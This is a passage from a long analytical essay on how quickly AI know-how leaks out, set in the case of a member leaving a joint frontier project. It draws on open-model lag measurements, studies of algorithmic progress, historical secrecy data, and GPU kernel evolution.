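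Two rumours, neither with a named source, support this explanation. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. If both are true, competitors had the skills and computing power to build such a model before September 2024 but did not know it was worth doing.

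The passing of time could explain some of the same facts. Q* existed in November 2023, but outsiders don't know when it began to work well. If that happened only in the summer of 2024, OpenAI kept a working method secret for a few months instead of ten. Everyone's underlying models also improved during 2024, which may have made reinforcement learning more productive for all developers at about the same time. A single case can't rule this out, but the release is the more likely trigger because several competitors succeeded soon after it and none did before.

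For a departing member, the date of the product launch would then matter more than the age of the idea. A member that left with full knowledge of Q* in November 2023 would have had about 14 months before R1 appeared, compared with about four if it had left on the day o1 was released. It could also have shortened its own lead by launching a reasoning model in early 2024, which would have shown everyone else that the idea worked.

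DeepSeek had the method when it released R1, but OpenAI was still ahead, having announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, a month earlier. o3 scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and an updated R1 from May 2025 scores 142.

GPT-4, an earlier advance, took much longer to match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a forum post based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, found that open models needed more than a year to reach GPT-4's level. Outsiders were further behind than the release dates suggest, because OpenAI had finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. GPT-4 may have taken longer to match because doing so required a very large new training run, whereas developers could add reasoning to models they already had.

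### Copying from an outline, and knowing in advance

Working from an outline of the method, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, within seven months. According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 used the attention mechanism and predicted structures directly from sets of related protein sequences, but did not know the exact architecture, the training innovations or the loss functions, which define the errors that training reduces. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the team's system, RoseTTAFold, came out.

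On proteins from the CASP14 prediction competition, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, by Ho's reading of a chart. He also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, so missing know-how may not explain the whole gap. The outline was enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and engineers who had worked on AlphaFold 2 could have supplied the missing details.

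Outsiders sometimes know a method before its developer publishes it. In 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla results on how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. Buck and Anders write that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the results before publication. They don't give a date or source, or say whether the two companies had run their own experiments or heard rumours.

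If they are right, an engineer who took this secret from DeepMind to a government programme just before publication would have had an advantage over everybody except two of the leading competitors. A departing member of a project can likewise have no head start on one rival and a long one on another, so a project that wants to estimate the head start has to decide which outsiders it is worried about.

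### How far open-weight models trail

The most regular measurements of how soon outsiders catch up compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025.

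Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag in cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

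More recent figures are at the upper end of AISI's range. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on a cyber index. In September, Epoch AI reported a lag of about seven months on a test of how well models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

The measured lag of open models behind closed ones can double depending on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, counts how many months after a closed model an open model first passed each of a series of scores. The lag is four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily find and train on. The lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

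| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
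| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Interpreting photographs of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months |

The figure for private benchmarks is probably the better estimate of the lag in general ability, since developers can tune their models to public tests. It may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party services, which sometimes degrade performance. The evidence conflicts on whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it was shrinking on cyber tasks, while the 17-benchmark analysis found that it was growing for capabilities in general.

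All these measurements show how long ago closed models were as good as the best open ones are now. But a departing member's head start depends on how soon outsiders will catch up, which nobody can measure until it happens. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in cyber capability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

Some well-funded companies catch up faster than open-weight developers do. In Epoch AI's data, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model with an ECI score between 153 and 157 in the three months from mid-November 2025 to mid-February 2026. The companies may have reached similar scores by different methods. But if a project's members worry mainly about well-funded private competitors, four to ten months is probably too long an estimate of the lag.

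### What distillation hides

Some of this catching up comes from distillation. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, though Ho calls the evidence patchy. Distillation doesn't take much data either. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might have supplied 100 billion tokens.

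Distilled copies are weaker than the original, especially when they are small. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, R1 scores 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. Ho also thinks that distillation can't fully explain how models learn to reason across many kinds of task, which usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower would still have to build the training environments and run that training itself.

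Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, may be weak at some tasks because the teacher's outputs left them out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. K3 does well on general benchmarks, but on a test of turning browser flaws into working attacks, it scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target, while the American models did in 20 of 41 tasks.

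The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's outputs. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain few examples of how to carry them out. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. The test results fit the accusation but don't prove it, since Moonshot may have put less work into K3's cyberattack skills.

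Buck and Anders note that if distillation closes part of the gap, the measured lag in capability is shorter than the lag in know-how. Suppose two developers have equal computing power, and the follower's model is as good as the leader's was four months ago. If the follower needed the leader's outputs to get that far, its own methods alone would have produced a weaker model, so it is more than four months behind in know-how.

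Open-weight developers also have less computing power than the leaders, which has the opposite effect, because part of their lag comes from a shortage of chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored within two ECI points of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released almost six months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If Moonshot did not distil, better methods and data must account for almost all of the elevenfold reduction, but if distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of 5, they need account for only about a factor of 2. The benchmark scores would be the same in either case, so they can't show how much Moonshot's engineers knew.

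### The view from inside

Buck and Anders ask how much an insider knows that a well-informed outsider doesn't. Buck's median guess is that taking a job at a frontier AI company would be about as useful to him as learning immediately everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. That is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked, but he has not run a proper survey.

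This figure is too specialized to use as an estimate of a departing member's head start, because Buck is asking about information that helps make AI safe. He considers algorithms and architecture the least important part of what insiders know, and he thinks no public change in architecture since GPT-1 in 2018 matters for understanding whether AI systems are aligned with human intentions. A state trying to build a powerful model would value such changes much more.

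Buck is also unusually well connected, and the foresight he has in mind includes rumours. An engineer in a country without such contacts would gain more from inside access. Some secrets also last much longer than Buck's average. OpenAI's work on reasoning stayed secret for about ten months, four times his overall figure, but he suspects that companies now have fewer such secrets. Employees don't learn everything either, because AI companies already restrict some information to certain staff. Buck estimates that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the chief executive.

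### Having the method without the chips

Ho's essay for Epoch AI argues that spreading knowledge doesn't by itself let followers compete. Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of the GLM models) combined. A better method helps poorer developers catch up only if it helps them more than it helps richer ones. If both adopt it, the richer side still has ten times the compute.

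Copying helps both sides, since the leaders also read their competitors' papers and hire their researchers. Copying also takes time. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the cost of research. Distillation does favour the followers, but Ho guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

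He admits his evidence is limited, and he doesn't rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models that would make up the difference. His conclusion is compatible with Buck's low figure. Outsiders could learn most of what insiders know within a few months and still be unable to match the insiders' models, because they can't afford to use it at the same scale.

A departing member with a tenth of the project's computing would be in the same position. It would still be ahead of outsiders with similar computing, because it would already know the results of experiments that MiniMax and Zhipu still have to run. It could begin its first large training run while others were still working out what the project had done.

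### Leaks in other industries and in weapons research

Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about what it was and how it worked generally leaked out within about a year. Secrets in those industries thus lasted somewhat longer than the current lag of open-weight models, although Mansfield measured when rivals obtained information and the AI studies measure when they release a comparable product.

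Rivals needed more time to use what they had learned. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reviews a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators took 70% as long as the innovator to bring their version to market and spent 65% as much. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of introduction.

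Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent. In many of those cases, long experience with related products had given the innovator know-how that its patents didn't disclose and that rivals found hard to get. A later study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, measured diffusion by how long other firms took to cite the work and found it much slower, at 4.8 years for technology.

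A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached a similar view of military secrets. It concluded that classified technical information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and that it was more reasonable to assume others would learn it in as little as one year, through independent discovery, espionage or other means. The task force also guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. These figures are the judgement of experienced scientists, including the physicist Edward Teller, and the task force offered no data to support them.

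The task force's reasoning is more useful than its numbers. It wrote that a reasonably sophisticated group can easily rediscover some kinds of technical information once it decides the effort is worthwhile. Elaborate secrecy in the United States and the Soviet Union did not long delay Britain or China in developing hydrogen bombs. The task force also thought that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, and its example was the discovery that an atomic bomb can be made to work. OpenAI similarly revealed that reasoning models can be made to work when it released o1.

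The task force therefore recommended leaving most research open and cutting classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. It wanted to focus protection on the stages close to production, where the secrets are detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. The nearest equivalents for AI developers are their exact training recipes, data preparation and records of failed runs. Outsiders learn little about these from using a finished model.

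## The few insights behind most of the gains

The Defense Science Board advised leaving basic discoveries open and guarding the details of production. A joint AI project would be wrong to follow that advice if most of the value lay in a few foundational insights that stay useful for years. The best evidence on how the value is distributed comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient over roughly a decade, and the new study tried to find out which changes were responsible.

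### Taking a transformer apart

The researchers built a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative. After each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | What it does | Compute saved by the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Placement of normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87-fold |
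| Optimizer (AdamW instead of SGD) | Sets how much each weight changes after an error | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation | Shapes the signal within each layer | 1.17-fold |
| Learning-rate schedule | Makes the adjustments larger or smaller as training goes on | under 1.05-fold |

None of these changes saved as much as half the compute, and together they saved less than their separate effects suggest. The researchers reverted four components at once to get something close to a 2017 transformer. If the effects multiplied, this should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55. The factor was 1.33 according to their fitted curves and 2.7 according to a comparison of individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run far worse than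 the original Model T.

If larger training recipes behave the same way, a departing member denied one part of a recipe could lose more than that part's share of the total gain, because the other parts were chosen to work with the missing one. The member could look for a public substitute, but would have to run experiments to find one that fits.

The whole change from an LSTM (an older architecture that reads text one word at a time) to the modern transformer cut compute 7.9-fold in these tiny models. Including rough published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts (networks that use only some of their parameters for each token) brings the total to about 76-fold. This leaves a factor of about 290 of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

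### Gains that grow with the training run

To look for the missing factor, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. They fitted a curve to each family:

**L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)**

C is training compute, L is the loss, and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. A larger α means the model improves faster as compute grows. The modern transformer has an α of 0.093, compared with 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

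The small difference between 0.093 and 0.067 compounds as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its training compute. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold at the loss the transformer reached with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29-fold at the loss it reached with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.) Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a factor of about 77, fairly close to the 60 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed to the transformer.

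The curves for the modern and 2017-style transformers, by contrast, are nearly parallel, so the improvements made since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute in a large run as in a small one.

A second change, to how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training text, also saves more in larger runs. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that if the budget grows tenfold, the model should be 5.4 times as large but the training text only 1.9 times as long. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of March 2022 found that model size and text should grow about equally. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule to small test models and to details such as which parameters were counted. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at the 1.3 × 10^22 they take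 as typical of 2023, and about 18 at 10^24.

With both changes extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the gains add up as follows.

| Change | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Because the factors multiply, the 3,360-fold gain can be divided into shares by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition: log 352 + log 3.7 + log 2.6 = 2.55 + 0.57 + 0.41 = 3.53. Efficiency rose by about three and a half successive tenfold steps, and the transformer accounts for two and a half of them. The two largest changes together account for (2.55 + 0.57) / 3.53, or 88%. Without them, a decade of work on the other changes would have raised efficiency by a factor of 2.6, and most of that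 is an allowance of 2 for mixture-of-experts taken from other papers.

### How much weight the reconstruction can bear

The total of 3,360 is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues still put it at 6,930 in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the current version, changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even when the curve is made to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The share from the two large changes is much more stable. It was close to 90% in the conference abstract, and the two changes still account for most of the total in the sensitivity tests.

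The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost no time learning how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly. The allowance for mixture-of-experts, however, is probably too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers, one that finds a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that finds a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute. That would make mixture-of-experts the third item on a still-short list of important insights.

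Better data is a more serious omission, because the experiments used the same text throughout. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data directly by combining public model recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2, with public text collections from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, the newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

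The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han measured only the gains that came after that change in architecture, and their figure of 3.7 fits the finding that later changes to the model were modest. But their result weakens the claim that two insights account for nearly all the value. Much of the gain in data came from better extraction and filtering of the same public web pages, for instance by training a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Filtering methods are know-how that an engineer can take to another job. They may matter less at the frontier, though, since Patel and Han expect large models to be less sensitive to poor text than the small ones they trained.

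They also point out that compute efficiency is the wrong measure for many changes to the model. Very large training runs tend to fail because the numbers inside the network explode or memory runs out, and much research has gone into preventing this. A huge model might not train at all without a normalization method that saves 9% of the compute in a tiny one. If a project protected only the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, a departing member would still have many small techniques that it would badly need for a large run.

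The reconstruction also omits post-training and everything after 2023, including reasoning models. There is therefore good evidence that a few insights account for most of the value in model design up to that year, but the same claim about AI development as a whole is plausible but unproven.

### Less for a member with few chips

If the largest gains grow with compute, a departing member with little compute gets less from the same knowledge. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training at 10^16 FLOP, all the progress they studied may amount to only a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would bring over ten years. Using earlier figures from the same study, Forethought calculates that methods improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept up with the growth in compute, but only 155-fold for one who stayed at 10^18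 FLOP.

Suppose the project discovers a new architecture that improves on today's as steeply as the transformer improved on the LSTM. A member that leaves with a hundredth of the project's compute would get about a sixth of the project's efficiency gain, because the advantage shrinks 2.4-fold with each tenfold cut in compute. The member would also be unable to do training runs as large as the project's.

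A small member could still be well ahead of outsiders with similar resources. It might never have found the insight by itself, because an innovation whose gain grows with scale can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. The opposite also happens: Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that do well in small runs and disappoint in large ones. A state that could never afford the large experiments would get their results. If it couldn't use them, it could pass them to someone with more chips, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest could happen with stolen insights.

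### Still useful, but no longer an advantage

The history of the best-known insights supports the claim that some of them last.

| Insight | First published | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | Still the standard architecture, with many parts replaced |
| Kaplan's rule for dividing compute | January 2020 | Superseded in March 2022 |
| Chinchilla's rule | March 2022 | Developers depart from it on purpose |
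| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | Still in use, alongside simpler variants |

The transformer has lasted longest in its original role. By the lower of the two estimates above, a team using the 2017 architecture without any of the later changes that the researchers reverted would need only a third more compute than a modern team in small training runs. That may be changing. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge notes that DeepSeek and Google have recently adopted bigger architectural changes than any that were common between 2022 and 2024, and that a new optimizer called Muon has begun to replace AdamW.

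The scaling laws have only partly gone out of date. Developers still fit curves to small runs to predict large ones, but Kaplan's rule lasted only 26 months, and anyone who relied on it for longer would have wasted compute. The Chinchilla rule still gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. But developers now care more about the cost of running the finished model, so they train smaller models on far more text, up to 100 times as much relative to model size as the rule recommends, according to Patel and Han. A departing member that knew the rule but not this change in priorities would build models that were expensive to run.

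The longevity of these insights gives no developer a lead over rivals who use the same methods. The transformer's 352-fold gain is over the LSTM, not over other developers' transformers. Gundlach and colleagues find that, as training budgets grow, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, they estimate that the same series has a twofold advantage that does not grow.

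An insight gives a departing member a head start only while outsiders lack it. Foundational insights stay useful for years, but that alone doesn't justify compartments, because an insight can remain useful long after outsiders learn it. The studies of algorithmic progress measure usefulness and contain almost no evidence on how long insights stay exclusive, since nearly all the insights they cover were public from an early date.

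If an insight stayed secret, the holder's advantage could grow with its training runs, judging by the 63% figure. But Forethought argues that outsiders would also find the insight more easily as their own compute grew. If no one had yet discovered the transformer, researchers who built even a poor version today would see such a large gain over an LSTM (perhaps 100-fold, instead of 1,000-fold for a good version) that they could hardly overlook it. On that view, the insights most worth keeping secret are also the hardest to keep secret for long, unless outsiders are short of compute.

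Kaplan's rule is a partial counterexample. By the formula above, a developer that followed it with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about the compute of GPT-3, needed roughly 11 times as much compute as under the Chinchilla rule. No correction appeared in print for over two years. It is unclear how closely developers followed the rule, and some may have found the error and kept quiet. Still, a large inefficiency that everyone shares can evidently go uncorrected in public for some time. Forethought's argument applies best to an insight that somebody has already thought of trying.

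### A secret with no model to use it on

Using learning from human feedback as an example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that early access to an insight gives an advantage that compounds with every later generation of models.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model rated highly. People preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

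In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed such improvements as equivalent increases in training compute. For following instructions, they estimated that the method was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase, and it cost about 0.3% as much as the original training run. On some other language benchmarks the estimate was more than 130-fold, and on many the method brought no gain. So one secret can give a departing member a very large advantage or none, depending on what the member wants the model to do.

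With a factor of 3,900 and a catch-up rate of 3, the head-start formula gives seven and a half years, which is far too long. Outsiders would have closed the gap in one step by finding the same method or copying it, rather than through general progress.

The timing also weakens the RAND example. The public description that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite is a June 2017 paper that applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Someone who stole the idea in 2016 would have had no language model worth using it on. Epoch AI thinks human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time even in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2.

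Experiments at Anthropic support that view. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the training made small models worse on a wide range of tests but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on many of them. Askell, Bai and colleagues had already found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that the benefits of simpler interventions grow with model size. Like the transformer, the method needed scale, and it would have been worth almost nothing in its first few years.

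The core idea became public in June 2017, and researchers applied it to summarizing text in 2019 and 2020. InstructGPT came nearly five years after the first paper. Late in that period, OpenAI's staff learned before outsiders did that the method would greatly improve a very large language model, and that was the valuable secret. An engineer who left OpenAI in 2021 knowing this could have used it at once, if the new employer had a large model and could hire people to rank answers.

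Something close to this happened. By December 2021, two of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had left OpenAI for Anthropic, as had Amanda Askell, who had worked on InstructGPT. Anthropic published its own results with the method in April 2022, one month after OpenAI's paper. So at least one competitor was barely behind, and the people who had moved there are obviously part of the reason. We can't tell from this case how much their experience was worth, because the basic method was public and Anthropic could train large models of its own.

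A joint project that published nothing might keep such an insight to itself for longer. No clear example shows how much longer, and the public record is biased because it omits any foundational insight that a company has kept secret. In the known cases, the period of exclusive use seems to have been much shorter than the period of usefulness. A project deciding what to compartmentalize would do better to ask how many outsiders have models large enough to benefit from an insight, and whether any of them has a reason to try it, than to ask how fundamental the insight is.

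## New chips and training experience: what must be relearned

The Defense Science Board wanted to concentrate secrecy on production details. In a frontier AI project, those include the code that drives its chips and the experience its engineers gain from large training efforts. New chips can make the code obsolete, and a team that stops training large models may lose some of its skill.

### Code written for one generation of chips

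Most developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, which releases a new generation about every two years. Recent generations are Ampere (the A100 chip), Hopper (the H100) and Blackwell (the B200 and the later B300). To get good speed from a chip, engineers write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation and are tailored to the chip's memory and processors.

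FlashAttention, a kernel for the attention step of a transformer, has the best public record of what happens to such code when the chips change. Attention takes three steps:

**S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV**

Q, K and V are tables of numbers with one row for each token of text. S holds a score for every pair of tokens, and softmax turns each row of scores into a row of weights, P, that add up to 1. For a text of 8,192 tokens, Q typically has about a million entries and S has 67 million. Ordinary code writes S and P to the chip's large, slow memory and reads them back. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, works through small tiles that fit in fast memory and never stores all of S. It computes the same result two to four times faster.

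Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, reported that that first version reached only 25 to 40% of the A100's theoretical peak speed, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90%. His second version divided the work better among the chip's processors and reached up to 73%. The same code ran faster on an H100, but used only about a third of what the new chip could do. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, rewrote it for Hopper and reached up to 75%. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, had to rewrite it again for Blackwell.

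| Version | Chip | Best speed (trillion operations a second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | about 125 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | H100 | 335 | about 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 740 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | up to 71% |

The best code for Ampere still ran on Hopper, but at a bit less than half the achievable speed. Code that uses Hopper's matrix-multiplication instructions doesn't run on Blackwell at all.

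Old code that still runs on a new chip can be badly balanced, because the parts of a chip don't improve at the same rate. Softmax needs an exponential for every entry of S, which a separate unit on the chip computes. For a tile of 256 by 128 entries, Zadouri and colleagues calculate that a B200 needs 2,048 clock cycles for the multiplications and 2,048 for the exponentials. Hopper multiplies at half the rate per cycle, so the same multiplications would take 4,096 cycles, and the exponentials could easily run alongside them. On Blackwell, the exponentials became a bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 relieves it by approximating some of them on other parts of the chip.

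The B300's exponential unit is twice as fast, which cuts the 2,048 cycles to 1,024 and removes most of the problem. About six months after FlashAttention-4's release, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, beat it by an average of 7.3% on the B200, in part by taking the exponential unit out of one main loop. They expect this change to help less on the B300. Smaller differences, such as the number of processors, also matter. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), the older GB200 had 152 processors available and the B300 had 148, so on the B300, code laid out for more than 148 processors left a few pieces of work for a second, almost empty round. In one test the B300 was slightly slower than the GB200, although its 4-bit multiplication units are 1.5 times as fast.

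The ideas behind the code lasted longer than the code itself. All the versions use tiles. FlashAttention-4 keeps a schedule from FlashAttention-3 in which the chip computes exponentials for one tile while it multiplies another, and Stashuk and colleagues started from FlashAttention-4's design. Dao worked on all four versions, and Jay Shah worked on the third, the fourth and the September 2026 improvement. In 2023 Dao predicted that Hopper's new instructions would bring another 1.5-fold to 2-fold speedup, and the third version achieved that a year later. So a departing member would gain more from one engineer who has rewritten such code before than from a copy of the code.

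### What a secret kernel would be worth

The FlashAttention teams published their code, so it isn't secret. If a joint project had kept FlashAttention-4 to itself, a departing member's advantage would still have been modest, because Nvidia supplies its own kernel library, cuDNN, to anyone who uses its chips. FlashAttention-4 is at most 1.3 times as fast as the version of cuDNN that Zadouri and colleagues tested.

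Attention is also only part of training. FlashAttention-2 made attention roughly twice as fast as the first version did, but when Dao trained models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, training as a whole became 1.3 times as fast on texts of about 8,000 tokens and only 4 to 8% faster on texts of about 2,000 tokens. There is also little speed left to gain on current chips. In one test on the B200, the kernel from Stashuk and colleagues kept the multiplication units busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so a perfect kernel would have been less than 4% faster.

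Better kernels save chip time without reducing the number of operations, so their value doesn't appear in a compute-equivalent gain. They would let a departing member train the same model sooner or on fewer chips, but they wouldn't help it train a better model under a treaty threshold counted in FLOP.

### Number formats and dividing a model

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. Ampere added a 16-bit format that suits neural networks, Hopper added 8-bit numbers and Blackwell added 4-bit ones. Halving the length can double the speed, but it increases rounding errors. Much of the know-how is keeping those errors from damaging the model. FlashAttention-3 reached almost 1,200 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, compared with 740 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Its 8-bit version also had 2.6 times less rounding error than a simpler 8-bit method.

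A member that lost access to new chips could not use such a recipe. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that the 8-bit speedups are unavailable on Ampere and older chips. But a recipe can also be developed before the chips that make it most useful. *Attn-QAT* (2026) describes a way to run attention with 4-bit numbers. On the B200, the slow exponential unit prevents most of the speedup. On Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, the researchers expect attention to run about twice as fast with a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. If a departing member knew the method, that knowledge would become more valuable once the member bought the new chips, provided that outsiders had not learned it.

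The *Attn-QAT* team released its code, and *FLAMIA* (2026) has already built on it. *FLAMIA*'s code is on the page of the research group at Yandex, a Russian company. The kernel released with *Attn-QAT* covered the forward pass, in which a model computes its output. *FLAMIA* adds the backward pass, which training needs to work out how to change the weights.

Engineers also have to divide a large model across chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 25 times the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. Training needs several times more. A team can give each group of chips different text, different layers of the network, or different pieces of the same matrix. Splitting a matrix requires constant communication, so it works well only among chips with very fast links. Nvidia's standard servers long joined eight chips this way, while its newer racks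 join 72, which changes the best way to divide a model. The team has to recalculate the best division for each new cluster, but an experienced engineer knows how to do it and which measurements to take.

How quickly this kind of knowledge goes out of date depends on when its owner changes hardware. If a departing member has the same B200s at home as the project uses, its kernels, formats and divisions remain as fast as on the day it left. They lose some of their value when the member buys the next generation of chips, and probably more if it has to switch to another manufacturer.

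### Cheaper chips as a substitute for a secret

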